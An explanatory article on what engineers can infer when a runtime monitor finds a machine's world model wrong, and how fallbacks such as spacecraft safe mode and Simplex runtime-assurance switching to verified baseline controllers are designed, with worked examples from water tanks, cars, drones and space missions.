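# Fallback Actions After a World Model Is Found to Be Wrong

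## What an invalidation alarm tells you and what it leaves unknown

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a machine will never cause a certain kind of harm, such as a pump flooding a tank or a self-driving car hitting the vehicle in front. The proof requires a *world model*, a description of the machine's surroundings and how its actions affect them. Control engineers have used these proofs for decades, and some researchers now propose them for advanced AI systems under the name Guaranteed Safe AI.

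World models simplify, and some turn out to be wrong while the machine is running. A careful design therefore includes a monitor, a program that compares events with the model's predictions and raises an alarm when the two no longer fit. After the alarm, the machine switches to its *fallback*, the behavior it uses when it can no longer rely on its normal mode. The designers have to choose the fallback in advance, knowing only what an alarm can establish.

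### What the proof covers

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking a verified model against a running system, and uses a water tank as its example. The tank may hold water up to level m. A controller runs at least once every ε seconds and sets the flow f, anywhere from draining one liter per second to adding one. It may not set f above (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. After t seconds the level is x + ft. Since t is never more than ε, the level cannot exceed x + (m − x) = m. The same argument applies each time the controller runs, so the tank never overflows.

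The proof shows that the tank never overflows if the water behaves as the model describes. If the inlet valve sticks open, that condition is false, and the proof no longer supports any conclusion, good or bad. As Mitsch and Platzer put it, "all bets are off." The tank may overflow, or someone may shut off the main in time.

The proof still applies even if the real tank differs from the model, as long as the model allows every change the tank can undergo. It therefore covers a controller that adds water at half the permitted rate, or one that runs more often than every ε seconds, but not one that runs less often than that.

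When the environment is partly random, the proof usually gives a probability of staying safe. A common tool is the barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state. B is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. A system that starts where B equals 0.01 therefore stays safe forever with a probability of at least 0.99. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates learned from data. If the real dynamics differ from those in the data, B may rise on average, and the proof then no longer guarantees the 0.99 probability.

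### How a monitor reaches an alarm

An *invalidation alarm* is a monitor's signal that the observations are inconsistent with the world model or too unlikely under it. When the model sets hard limits, the observations are either consistent with it or not. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) checks this by searching for states, inputs and noise values that could have produced the data under the model. If the search proves that none exist, and the model was precise to begin with, something abnormal has happened.

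Probabilistic models rarely rule anything out so cleanly, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a robot moving along a row of cells. According to the robot's world model, a command to step right succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85; otherwise the robot slips left. In reality, a wind is blowing, and the step succeeds with a probability of 0.95.

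The monitor tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets all of it on each step. It raises the alarm if the money reaches 20 dollars. A step to the right multiplies the money by 1.1, and a step to the left multiplies it by 0.4. If the model is right, the gambler cannot expect to profit. Even if the probability of a step to the right is 0.85, the highest the model allows, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

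In the wind, the account's natural logarithm rises by about 0.045 per step on average. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm comes after roughly 67 steps. This number varies a good deal with luck, because one slip cancels the gains of nearly ten successes. Even a run with no slips needs 32 steps.

The monitor's *false-alarm rate* here is 5 percent over the whole run, however long the robot keeps going. Its *detection delay* is the time between the model becoming wrong and the alarm, about 67 steps if the wind blew from the start. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 means waiting until the account reaches 1,000, which raises the delay to about 154 steps.

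Statisticians also measure false alarms by the average time until one occurs. In Gary Lorden's 1971 theory, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reviews, the designer fixes that average and then tries to keep the worst expected detection delay short. A machine that runs for years under this convention will probably raise some false alarms, and how many of its fallbacks are unnecessary depends on how often the model really fails. Anyone comparing two monitors needs to know which convention each false-alarm figure follows.

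The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is right. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a simulated system after weakening its controller by 5 percent, enough to break the condition behind its safety certificate at every step. The monitors raised an alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. After a 20 percent weakening, all three raised an alarm in every run, with median delays between 1,349 and 2,264 observations.

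Some monitors can also miss an error no matter how long it lasts. Suppose the robot in the wind chooses left and right equally often. Steps to the right now fail 5 percent of the time and steps to the left 45 percent, which averages out to 25 percent, the failure rate at the center of the model's range. Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor cannot detect this wind if it uses only the predicted probabilities and not the direction of movement. When the robot mostly chose left, that kind of monitor raised an alarm after about 1,200 steps, while one that also used the robot's position needed about 350.

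### What remains open after the alarm

An alarm shows, with a known chance of error, that the data do not fit the model, but not which part of the model is wrong. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates detecting a fault from isolating its type and estimating its severity, and proves that isolation is sometimes impossible. Roughly, each fault in a sensor or an actuator (a part that moves or drives something, such as a valve or a brake) pushes the measurements and their rates of change in a characteristic direction. If a combination of other faults can push in the same direction, no calculation on those measurements can distinguish the fault from that combination.

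One defective sensor can also make healthy ones look defective when the check compares each reading with the others, as Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera found in their work on power plants, *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013). Blaming the wrong component is a different error from a false alarm, so a monitor with a low false-alarm rate may still be poor at identifying the fault. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) derives a separate bound for this error.

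The alarm also doesn't measure the size of the error. The gambler's account stands at about 20 when the alarm goes off, whether the model was badly wrong for a short time or slightly wrong for a long one. The delay gives a hint of the size, but only to someone who knows when the error began. It also depends on how often the system visits the conditions in which the model fails. In a simulated building that Giacobbe and colleagues tested, raising the heating loss from 8 to 12 percent cut the median delay of their best monitor from 3,043 observations to 732. The larger loss made violations both stronger and more frequent.

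Estimating how wrong the model is takes a different tool from the alarm. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that keeps a running interval estimate of how well the model has predicted the system so far. They point out that, without some assumption about the environment, observations can't support conclusions about how well the model will predict the system in the future.

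Rejecting one model does not supply another. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 ends by accepting one of two hypotheses. As Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average when the observations are independent and identically distributed. But someone has to specify both hypotheses beforehand, and the test can still accept one of them if neither is true. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make the same point about learned world models, arguing that if a model does not represent a hazard as a possibility, better-calibrated probabilities will not add it.

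Finally, the alarm does not show whether the machine is in danger now. Cao and colleagues state that their alarm means the certificate has lost statistical support and does not predict that the system will enter an unsafe state. The robot in the wind, for example, set off the alarm because its steps to the right were succeeding *more* often than the model allowed. Mitsch and Platzer warn of the opposite and worse case, in which a deviation can already have made the system unsafe by the time measurements reveal it.

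### Four causes and a slippery road

For example, a car might be traveling at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour) with an obstacle ahead. Its designers have proved it safe for a tire-road friction coefficient of 0.7. This coefficient is the greatest horizontal force the tires can pass to the road, divided by the load on them. The car is now on a road where the coefficient is 0.3. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on simulating driving in bad weather, gives 0.8 to 1.0 for dry, bare road and 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow, and uses 0.34 for a flooded surface.

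The mistake is realistic. Current emergency-braking systems assume dry-road friction to avoid false positives, according to *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026). An ordinary drive may not expose the mistake. The available friction generally becomes apparent only at the limits of the tires' grip, according to *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026). A cruising car stays far from those limits.

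Hariharan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize snow and ice while a car is cruising. The better one caught 92 percent of slippery samples, though overlap between training and test data may have inflated that figure. Smoothing the output also adds about three seconds of delay. A car with no such classifier may get its first evidence of a slippery road when it brakes hard and slows down less than its world model predicts.

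Suppose the invalidation alarm goes off at that moment. The road may be slippery, meaning the environment has changed. In that case the brakes and sensors still work as designed, and the car should keep braking, allow for a much longer stop, and steer gently, because braking and steering share the tires' limited grip.

The brakes may instead be delivering only part of the force the controller commands. If an actuator has failed on a dry road, the tires still have plenty of grip, so a sharp swerve or a second braking system could prevent a crash. On ice, the same swerve might spin the car.

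A failed sensor could produce the same alarm. If the car is slowing as it should but the accelerometer reads low, the right response is to stop using the accelerometer and rely on other instruments, because a controller that keeps using the faulty reading will correct for a problem that does not exist.

The last possibility is a false alarm, where a run of noisy readings triggers the alarm by chance and nothing is wrong. In that case, the best response would have been to carry on, and any drastic maneuver only adds risk.

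Besides these four possible causes, Mitsch and Platzer list a wrong control decision and the use of a system outside the conditions its designers specified. Telling the causes apart requires more information than the alarm provides. *WATCH* (2025), a method for monitoring deployed AI models, runs a second monitor to check whether the inputs have changed. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, it is more likely that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In the car, wheels that begin to lock under light braking would suggest a problem with the road rather than the brakes. Such checks take time, and the obstacle is getting closer, so the fallback may have to begin before the cause is known.

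### Why some assumption has to remain

No fallback is safe against everything that might have gone wrong. For any action the car might take, one can describe a world in which that action causes a crash, and if the alarm has removed the world model without replacing it, that world is still possible. Even braking, which looks sound, can end in a crash. If friction may be arbitrarily close to zero, no stopping distance is guaranteed to be long enough, and if the brakes may grip on only one side, braking can swing the car into oncoming traffic. Leaving the controls alone is also a choice, and it too leads to a crash in some worlds.

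In the water tank example, suppose an unexpected inflow adds at most d liters per second. If d is at most 1, the controller can keep the level from rising by falling back to draining one liter per second. If d is 2, an inflow at that limit will raise the level whatever the controller does. The proof for the fallback therefore depends on the limit d, just as the original proof depended on the original model.

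Mitsch and Platzer show that safety guarantees are impossible if the real system might be infinitely far from the model. Their fallbacks are proven safe only when the deviation has a known bound. Without one, the fallbacks are a best effort, made as early as possible. For the car, the remaining assumption might be that friction never drops below some low figure and that the brakes pull evenly. This requires much less friction than the 0.7 that the first proof needed, so it is more likely to hold in bad conditions, and engineers can test it before the car is on the road.

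## Choosing what to fall back to

An alarm helps only if the machine has something to switch to. *Runtime assurance* means keeping an unverified function safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that this requires a backup and a rule for switching, as well as an alarm.

Some backups also need preparation long before anything goes wrong. Hayden and Tumer (2005) note in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* that a Space Shuttle docked at the International Space Station had to keep enough propellant to undock in an emergency and reach the nearest landing site. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let a full-size autonomous race car drive at the limits of its grip in the rain. Their system returned control to a trusted driving mode while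 that mode could still recover the car.

The table compares six types of fallback.

| Fallback | What needs to be true | How long it stays safe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The system is safe at rest and has room to come to rest | Indefinitely, unless standing still becomes dangerous | A warehouse robot halts |
| Hold the present state | The system can measure its state and counter disturbances | Until the fuel or battery runs low | A drone hovers |
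| Retreat to a known state | The way back is open and the system has kept enough fuel for it | As long as the reserve lasts, then as long as the destination is safe | A docked Shuttle leaves the station and lands |
| Continue within tighter limits | The new limits leave enough margin for the error in the model | As long as the error stays within that margin | A car slows down and keeps to its lane |
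| Switch to an independent controller | The controller does not use the faulty part and can recover from the current state | As long as the controller's own assumptions hold | A race car returns to a trusted driving mode |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available, understands the situation and has time to act | Only as long as the system can stay safe while it waits | Mission control corrects a fault on a spacecraft |

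Designers often combine these. A handover in particular needs another fallback to cover the wait.

### When a safe state exists

Stopping is the simplest fallback where it works. A nuclear reactor can shut down its chain reaction within seconds, and a ground robot can brake to a halt. An airplane can't stop in flight, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air.

Engineers describe this as the difference between *fail-safe* and *fail-operational* design. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that publications define these terms in conflicting ways. In one definition they report, from the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, a fail-safe system detects a failure and quickly reaches a safe state, while a fail-operational system keeps providing at least a minimal service despite the failure.

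Kopetz adds that the safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. A computer that shuts itself down after an error may leave a robot safely parked, but the same shutdown could be fatal in an airplane that needs the computer to move its control surfaces, unless a second computer takes over.

An airplane is in a safe state when it is parked on the ground, but reaching that state can take hours of controlled flight. The practical question is therefore how long a system must keep working after a fault. Some of the publications that Stolte and colleagues reviewed define "fail-operational" roughly this way, as maintaining a core function until the system reaches a defined state.

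A shutdown can also leave some dangers in place. A tripped reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which Stolte and colleagues also report, a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation.

### What spacecraft safe mode does

A spacecraft can't stop either, but for most of its mission it can wait, because it coasts without using its engine. Its standard fallback, *safe mode*, relies on this. According to *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the spacecraft typically abandons the stored commands it was following, powers off nonessential equipment, including its science instruments, and stops nonessential processes.

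A spacecraft falls back to a safe state that preserves whatever it needs to survive and communicate with Earth. NASA's software design principles define this state as one where the spacecraft has a stable temperature and orientation, generates more power than it uses, can receive commands, and transmits a signal. If these needs conflict, JPL prioritizes keeping the hardware safe, then receiving commands, then sending data.

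JPL expects a spacecraft to survive in this state for at least two weeks. NASA also gives 14 days as typical, based on the time between contacts with the ground, so that missing one contact is not an emergency. During that time, ground controllers diagnose the fault and restore normal operation. If the onboard computer keeps restarting, NASA's principles require each restart to use less of the stored information about time, orientation and equipment, because any of it may be causing the problem.

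Safe mode can last much longer than two weeks. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in it from August to December 2009, according to JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* (2009). Juno entered it unexpectedly four times between its arrival at Jupiter in 2016 and April 2025 and recovered fully each time, SatNews (2025) reported. But a spacecraft loses work while it is in safe mode. Two of Juno's four events happened during a single close pass of Jupiter, and SciTechDaily reported that its instruments stayed off for the rest of that flyby.

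### Why mission designers turn it off

Waiting endangers the mission when a spacecraft has to act at a particular moment. To enter orbit around a planet or moon, for example, it usually has to fire its engine on arrival, or it will fly past. If it goes into safe mode instead, the hardware may survive but the mission fails. During such critical events, JPL therefore reverses its usual priorities and requires fault protection to put the success of the event ahead of the safety of the spacecraft.

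False alarms also do more harm at such moments. On the NEAR mission to the asteroid Eros, fault-protection software aborted the orbit-insertion burn because the engine's normal startup exceeded a safety threshold. Hayden and Tumer attribute the abort to a threshold set too low for that spacecraft.

NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE, which arrived at the Moon in October 2013, shows how much a team may have to change its goals. *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, by Cannon, Berg and colleagues, reports that a five-minute delay to the first burn would still have allowed most of the science objectives. A 15-minute delay would have left only the minimum, and a delay of more than 20 minutes would have made the mission unviable.

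Safe mode would have turned LADEE away from the direction it had to face for the burn. The team therefore disabled most automatic responses in advance and had the software report faults to operators instead. Normally, the control system aborted a burn if the spacecraft pointed more than 10 degrees off target. The team raised that limit to 180 degrees, which in effect removed it. They also loaded alternative startup software so that a restarted computer would turn LADEE back to the burn direction rather than enter safe mode.

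These changes also carried risks. One of the disabled responses would have closed the valves if a small thruster leaked, and a leak could have set LADEE spinning quickly. The team accepted that risk for a short period because a needless interruption could have made them lose the mission.

They also divided the insertion into six phases with different responses to faults. Early on, operators had time to investigate. While LADEE was behind the Moon, they had no contact with it, and success depended mainly on its redundant systems. After it reappeared, they expected to have about five minutes before the burn, which left little time for diagnosis.

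If the burn failed to start, operators would check five telemetry signals and act only if at least four indicated a failure. They would then carry out every prepared correction, from resetting a circuit breaker to running the burn sequence again, without first finding out which one was needed. This approach does not require the alarm to identify the cause, but it works only when the list of likely causes is short and the corrections do not interfere with one another. The insertion went as planned, so no real fault tested these preparations.

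Another approach is to change the event so that a failure leaves time to try again. *Low-Thrust Approach and Gravitational Capture at Mercury*, by Jehn, Campagnola and colleagues, describes how they did this while planning the European-Japanese mission BepiColombo. In a conventional arrival, an engine failure would have sent the spacecraft back into interplanetary space. They found a path on which the gravity of Mercury and the Sun would keep it circling the planet about five times before it escaped, even if the engine never fired. Course corrections of 5 meters per second or less would allow new attempts at three of the later close approaches, the first 11 days after the failure.

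BepiColombo launched six years later than that plan assumed but used the same kind of approach. On November 21, 2026, a software glitch ended its insertion burn early, and controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. The burn had delivered 77 percent of the planned change in velocity. This left the spacecraft in a 75-hour orbit instead of a 58-hour one, according to Emily B's *BepiColumbo Orbits Mercury Despite Curtailed Insertion Burn* (2026). The shortened burn was still enough for capture, so controllers did not need a second attempt. They can make up the difference by adjusting the many smaller burns already in the plan.

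### Safe now, stuck later

An override can keep a machine safe for the moment but make the rest of its task impossible. This problem is common, and LADEE's safe mode is an extreme example. A car that slows down whenever its predictions are uncertain may never hit anything, but it may run out of fuel before it reaches its destination.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies this in a driving simulator. The car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach a goal with limited fuel. Before the car carries out a command, a monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback is to slow down and keep to the lane.

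The researchers then gave the car faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times. Without a monitor, the car completed about 44 percent of its missions. Simplex, a standard design that switches to a simpler, trusted controller, did no better. It checked only for driving hazards and detected none of the mission faults. The mission-level monitor raised the success rate to about 73 percent.

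Frequent intervention did not help by itself. A monitor that checked only the mission's current state triggered about 30 fallbacks per run, and the success rate stayed at 44 percent. Looking ahead one step raised the success rate to 52 percent with about 17 fallbacks per run, and looking ahead four steps raised it to 72 percent with about five.

The fallback was the weak point. In all 30 runs that failed under the mission-level monitor, the car had switched to its fallback before failing. Tsai and Hariri classify 24 of the 30 as failures of driving safety, and 21 involved dense traffic. Slowing down and keeping to the lane was evidently the wrong response in some of those situations.

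The monitor uses a model to predict the rest of the mission, and these tests put the faults in the commands, not in that model. If an invalidation alarm has shown that the model is wrong, its predictions may be wrong too. Designers therefore need to work out beforehand which fallbacks leave the task possible, using only assumptions they expect to hold after the alarm.

### A fallback for every state

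The right fallback depends on the state of the system and the phase of its task, so designers need to prepare a list of fallbacks. Suppose a delivery drone flies at 10 meters per second and has to cross a lake 1,200 meters wide. Its designers could proceed as follows.

1. **List the states the drone can be in.** These include its position, its remaining battery and the phase of the delivery. On the ground, over land and over water are separate cases.
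2. **Name a fallback for each state, with its assumptions.** On the ground, the drone switches off its motors. Over land, it descends, assuming the area below is clear. Over water, it flies to the nearest shore, assuming a headwind of at most 5 meters per second.
3. **Follow each fallback to its end.** Hovering over the lake while waiting for an operator is safe at first, but it uses the battery power that the drone needs to reach the shore. The designers have to limit the hovering time or rule it out.
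4. **Mark the states that have no fallback, and keep the drone out of them in normal operation.** In the middle of the lake, the drone is 600 meters from either shore. Against the strongest headwind allowed for, it covers 5 meters per second, so it needs 120 seconds to get there. With less battery than that, it has no fallback. It should therefore start across only if it will still have 120 seconds of flight left at the middle, plus enough to land.

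Berrueta and colleagues formalize the last step. They calculate in advance a region of states around a trusted path and prove that the recovery mode will return the vehicle to the path from anywhere in that region, even with limited disturbances and model errors. The aggressive driving mode needs no such proof, as long as the system switches to recovery mode before the vehicle leaves the region.

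Some missions have to pass through a state with no fallback. Hayden and Tumer call an event "hard" if its failure has irreversible consequences, and they focus on the go/no-go check just before it, the last chance to decide whether to continue. A drone can turn back at the edge of the lake, but LADEE could have waited only a few minutes before the delay reduced the science it could do, so its team also had to prepare for faults during the burn.

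## Switching to a verified baseline controller

A fallback needs a rule for when to use it. The system must switch before the fallback can no longer keep it safe, but not so early that the more capable controller is rarely used. The *Simplex architecture*, the standard design that Tsai and Hariri tested, uses a rule backed by a proof, in which the system switches to the simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still take over safely.

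### Origin in software upgrades

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s to let factories and armed forces upgrade control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve its product. The improvement required a small software change, but the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager therefore persuaded management not to make the improvement.

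Running copies of a program on several computers and using the majority's output does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Sha and colleagues solved this by no longer requiring identical outputs. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both keep the *plant*, the physical system under control, within its safety limits. The system can then monitor the plant while a new controller runs and remove that controller if the plant leaves those limits. To demonstrate this, they had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs. Sha and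 colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

Sha described the idea more generally in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### Three parts and a control cycle

The *advanced controller* runs the plant in normal operation, but engineers can't prove it safe, perhaps because it is a neural network or keeps learning. The *baseline controller* is simpler and has a safety proof. The *decision module* chooses between the two controllers at regular intervals. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, as Phan, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

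The decision module must act before the plant breaks a safety limit. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the plant safe forever. They set no time limit because the baseline controller may need a long time to overcome the plant's momentum.

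The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller keeps the plant safe. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues require that the region contain no unsafe state and that a plant starting inside it never leave under the baseline controller.

The switching rule is to hand over if the advanced controller could take the plant out of this region before the next decision. Each cycle has four steps:

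1. The decision module measures the plant's state and reads the advanced controller's command.
2. It uses a model of the plant to compute every state the plant could pass through during the cycle under that command, and every state it could be in at the end.
3. If all the states along the way are safe and all the end states are in the recoverable region, the plant receives the command.
4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

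The car in the earlier example is traveling at 15 meters per second toward an obstacle. Its world model gives a friction coefficient of 0.7, so the car can brake at 0.7 g, or about 6.9 meters per second squared. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 16.4 meters. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 1.5 meters before the next decision. The baseline controller must therefore take over if the gap to the obstacle is below 17.9 meters.

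Suppose the gap is 18.5 meters at one decision. It will be 17.0 meters at the next, which is still enough to stop, so the advanced controller keeps control. At 17.0 meters, waiting another cycle would leave only 15.5 meters, which is too short to stop, so the baseline controller takes over and brakes. The car stops 0.6 meters short of the obstacle.

The 17.9-meter limit applies to a car holding its speed. If the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, the limit rises to 18.3 meters. A decision module that couldn't read the command would have to assume the strongest possible acceleration and switch even earlier.

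### The proof and its assumptions

Yang and colleagues sketch a safety proof by induction over the decisions. The plant starts in the recoverable region. Suppose it is in the region at some decision. If the check succeeds, the plant stays safe during the cycle and is in the region again at the next decision. If the check fails, the baseline controller takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the plant safe from then on.

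The argument places no demands on the quality of the advanced controller's commands. It does assume the following:

- The plant starts in the recoverable region.
- The baseline controller behaves as its proof describes.
- The decision module knows the plant's state, or allows for the measurement error.
- It also knows the advanced controller's command, which stays constant until the next decision. Without this, it needs safe limits on what the plant might do.
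- The check finishes in time, and the switch takes effect without delay.
- The hardware works. Yang and colleagues say that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures, although Sha and colleagues used a group of three computers to cover some of them.
- The model of the plant is correct, or at least allows everything the plant can do.

The proof depends on the plant model because engineers use it to compute the recoverable region and the decision module uses it to predict the next cycle.

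A machine with several Simplex units must also coordinate them. Phan and colleagues studied a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery is low, the baseline controller for mission planning sends it back to the last power station it visited. This works only if the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. The baseline controller for navigation guarantees this by backtracking, but the advanced one does not. Navigation must therefore switch to its baseline controller whenever mission planning does.

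### Computing the region in advance

For the car, a simple formula gives the recoverable region. Most plants require a harder calculation, and engineers usually settle for a region smaller than the true one. This is safe, but it makes the decision module switch more often than necessary.

The earliest method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which resembles energy and falls while the baseline controller runs. If all states where the function is at most some value c are safe, they form a recoverable region, because the plant could leave only if the function rose. When the plant and the baseline controller are both linear, engineers can find such a function efficiently by solving a set of matrix inequalities.

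Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a mass on a damped spring, whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. They use the states where the function 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v² is at most 1. These states form an ellipse that covers about 69 percent of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, but this cannot be shown with this function and limit.

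A Lyapunov function also proves more than safety requires, since it shows that the plant settles down. A barrier certificate proves only that the plant stays safe. The certificates described earlier gave a probability of staying safe, but they can guarantee it for a plant without randomness. The function B must be positive in every unsafe state, must be zero or negative in every starting state, and must never rise under the baseline controller. B then stays at or below zero, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

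Yang and colleagues tried this on a water tank whose level rises and falls without settling. The level has to stay between 0 and 11, and their recoverable region covers nearly all of that range, from 0.04 to 10.97. Computing the certificate took 1.1 seconds, and a separate program then verified it in 0.2 seconds. This check is useful because the optimization software can return wrong answers.

Their second example, a car approaching a stop sign at position 11.3, needed a larger margin. They found a certificate only after making the baseline controller aim to stop at least 1.3 units before the sign.

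### Checking recovery while the system runs

Another option is *reachability analysis*, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant can reach. The set is usually somewhat too large, and the excess tends to grow the further ahead the calculation extends. The amount of computation also rises steeply with the number of variables. Yang and colleagues therefore use reachability only for the next cycle and rely on the barrier certificate for everything after that.

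Johnson, Bak and others published a real-time method in 2016 and applied it to an inverted pendulum. The method uses a Lyapunov ellipse, a set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe. When the plant is near the edge of the ellipse, the decision module computes whether the baseline controller could bring it back inside within a fixed time and keep it safe on the way. If so, the advanced controller may stay in control, even if the plant leaves the ellipse.

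Some systems simulate only one recovery maneuver. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters projects the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up. If that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system performs the maneuver. Here, the pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds before the system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

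These methods all need a baseline controller that engineers trust. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes that requirement. Its decision module always stores a sequence of commands that it has already verified to be permanently safe. For a car, the commands might steer it to the side of the road and stop it.

In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds commands to form a complete backup plan. The decision module simulates the plan, or uses reachability analysis if the plant's behavior is uncertain. If the plan is safe, the system stores it in place of the old one and carries out the new plan's first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the old plan. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow,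 even if both controllers are faulty.

A simulation can't run forever, so each plan has to end in a situation that clearly stays safe. In a test with simulated robots, each plan had to end with the robots moving at constant speed along paths that never cross. Twelve robots had to swap sides of a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The decision module rejected the advanced controller's proposal 10 times, and all the robots reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other. For a group of seven, a reachability check that allowed for small disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

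Mehmood and colleagues also simulated F-16s flying toward one another across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while black-box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone allowed a collision, while black-box Simplex kept the aircraft 1,500.5 feet apart.

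Black-box Simplex also interfered less when the networks were already safe. With four aircraft, the networks kept a distance of 5,342 feet by making large detours. Black-box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes, with a minimum distance of 1,600 feet.

This approach requires more computation during operation. The flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor handled all 15 in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in a two-second cycle, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system would need faster computation or shorter plans, or it would often have to follow its stored plan.

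### Growing the region and choosing among baselines

Maderbacher and colleagues start with a region computed in advance and try to enlarge it when the advanced controller reaches the edge. In their simplest example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial region runs from −1 to 2. The advanced controller issues a command that would raise x to 4. The system tries to prove that the baseline controller could recover from there and succeeds, so the region now extends to 4. At 6, the proof fails because the baseline controller would let x rise past 8. The system then has to switch, unless it can repair the baseline controller.

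The method was tested with a simulated race car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, an ordinary check about 10 milliseconds, and a proof to enlarge the region less than a second. If a proof takes too long, the baseline controller can take over while it runs, and the system can use the result later. The first lap needed many proofs, but the number settled at around 40 per lap as the region adapted to the car's usual route.

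Each proof covers a small area around the new state. With the area's size setting at 0.25, the system enlarged the region 2,945 times in 7.5 laps and used the baseline controller 123 times. With the setting at 1.0, it enlarged the region only 803 times but used the baseline controller 268 times, because proofs about larger areas failed more often.

A system can also have several baseline controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path and has two baseline controllers, one aiming for 1.0 meter per second and the other for 1.5. The slower controller can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner.

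Before deployment, they computed separate recoverable regions for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes per controller. During operation, the decision module uses only the curvatures that the robot may meet while recovering. The advanced controller keeps control as long as at least one baseline controller could recover from the predicted state. The system can also switch between the two baseline controllers during a recovery.

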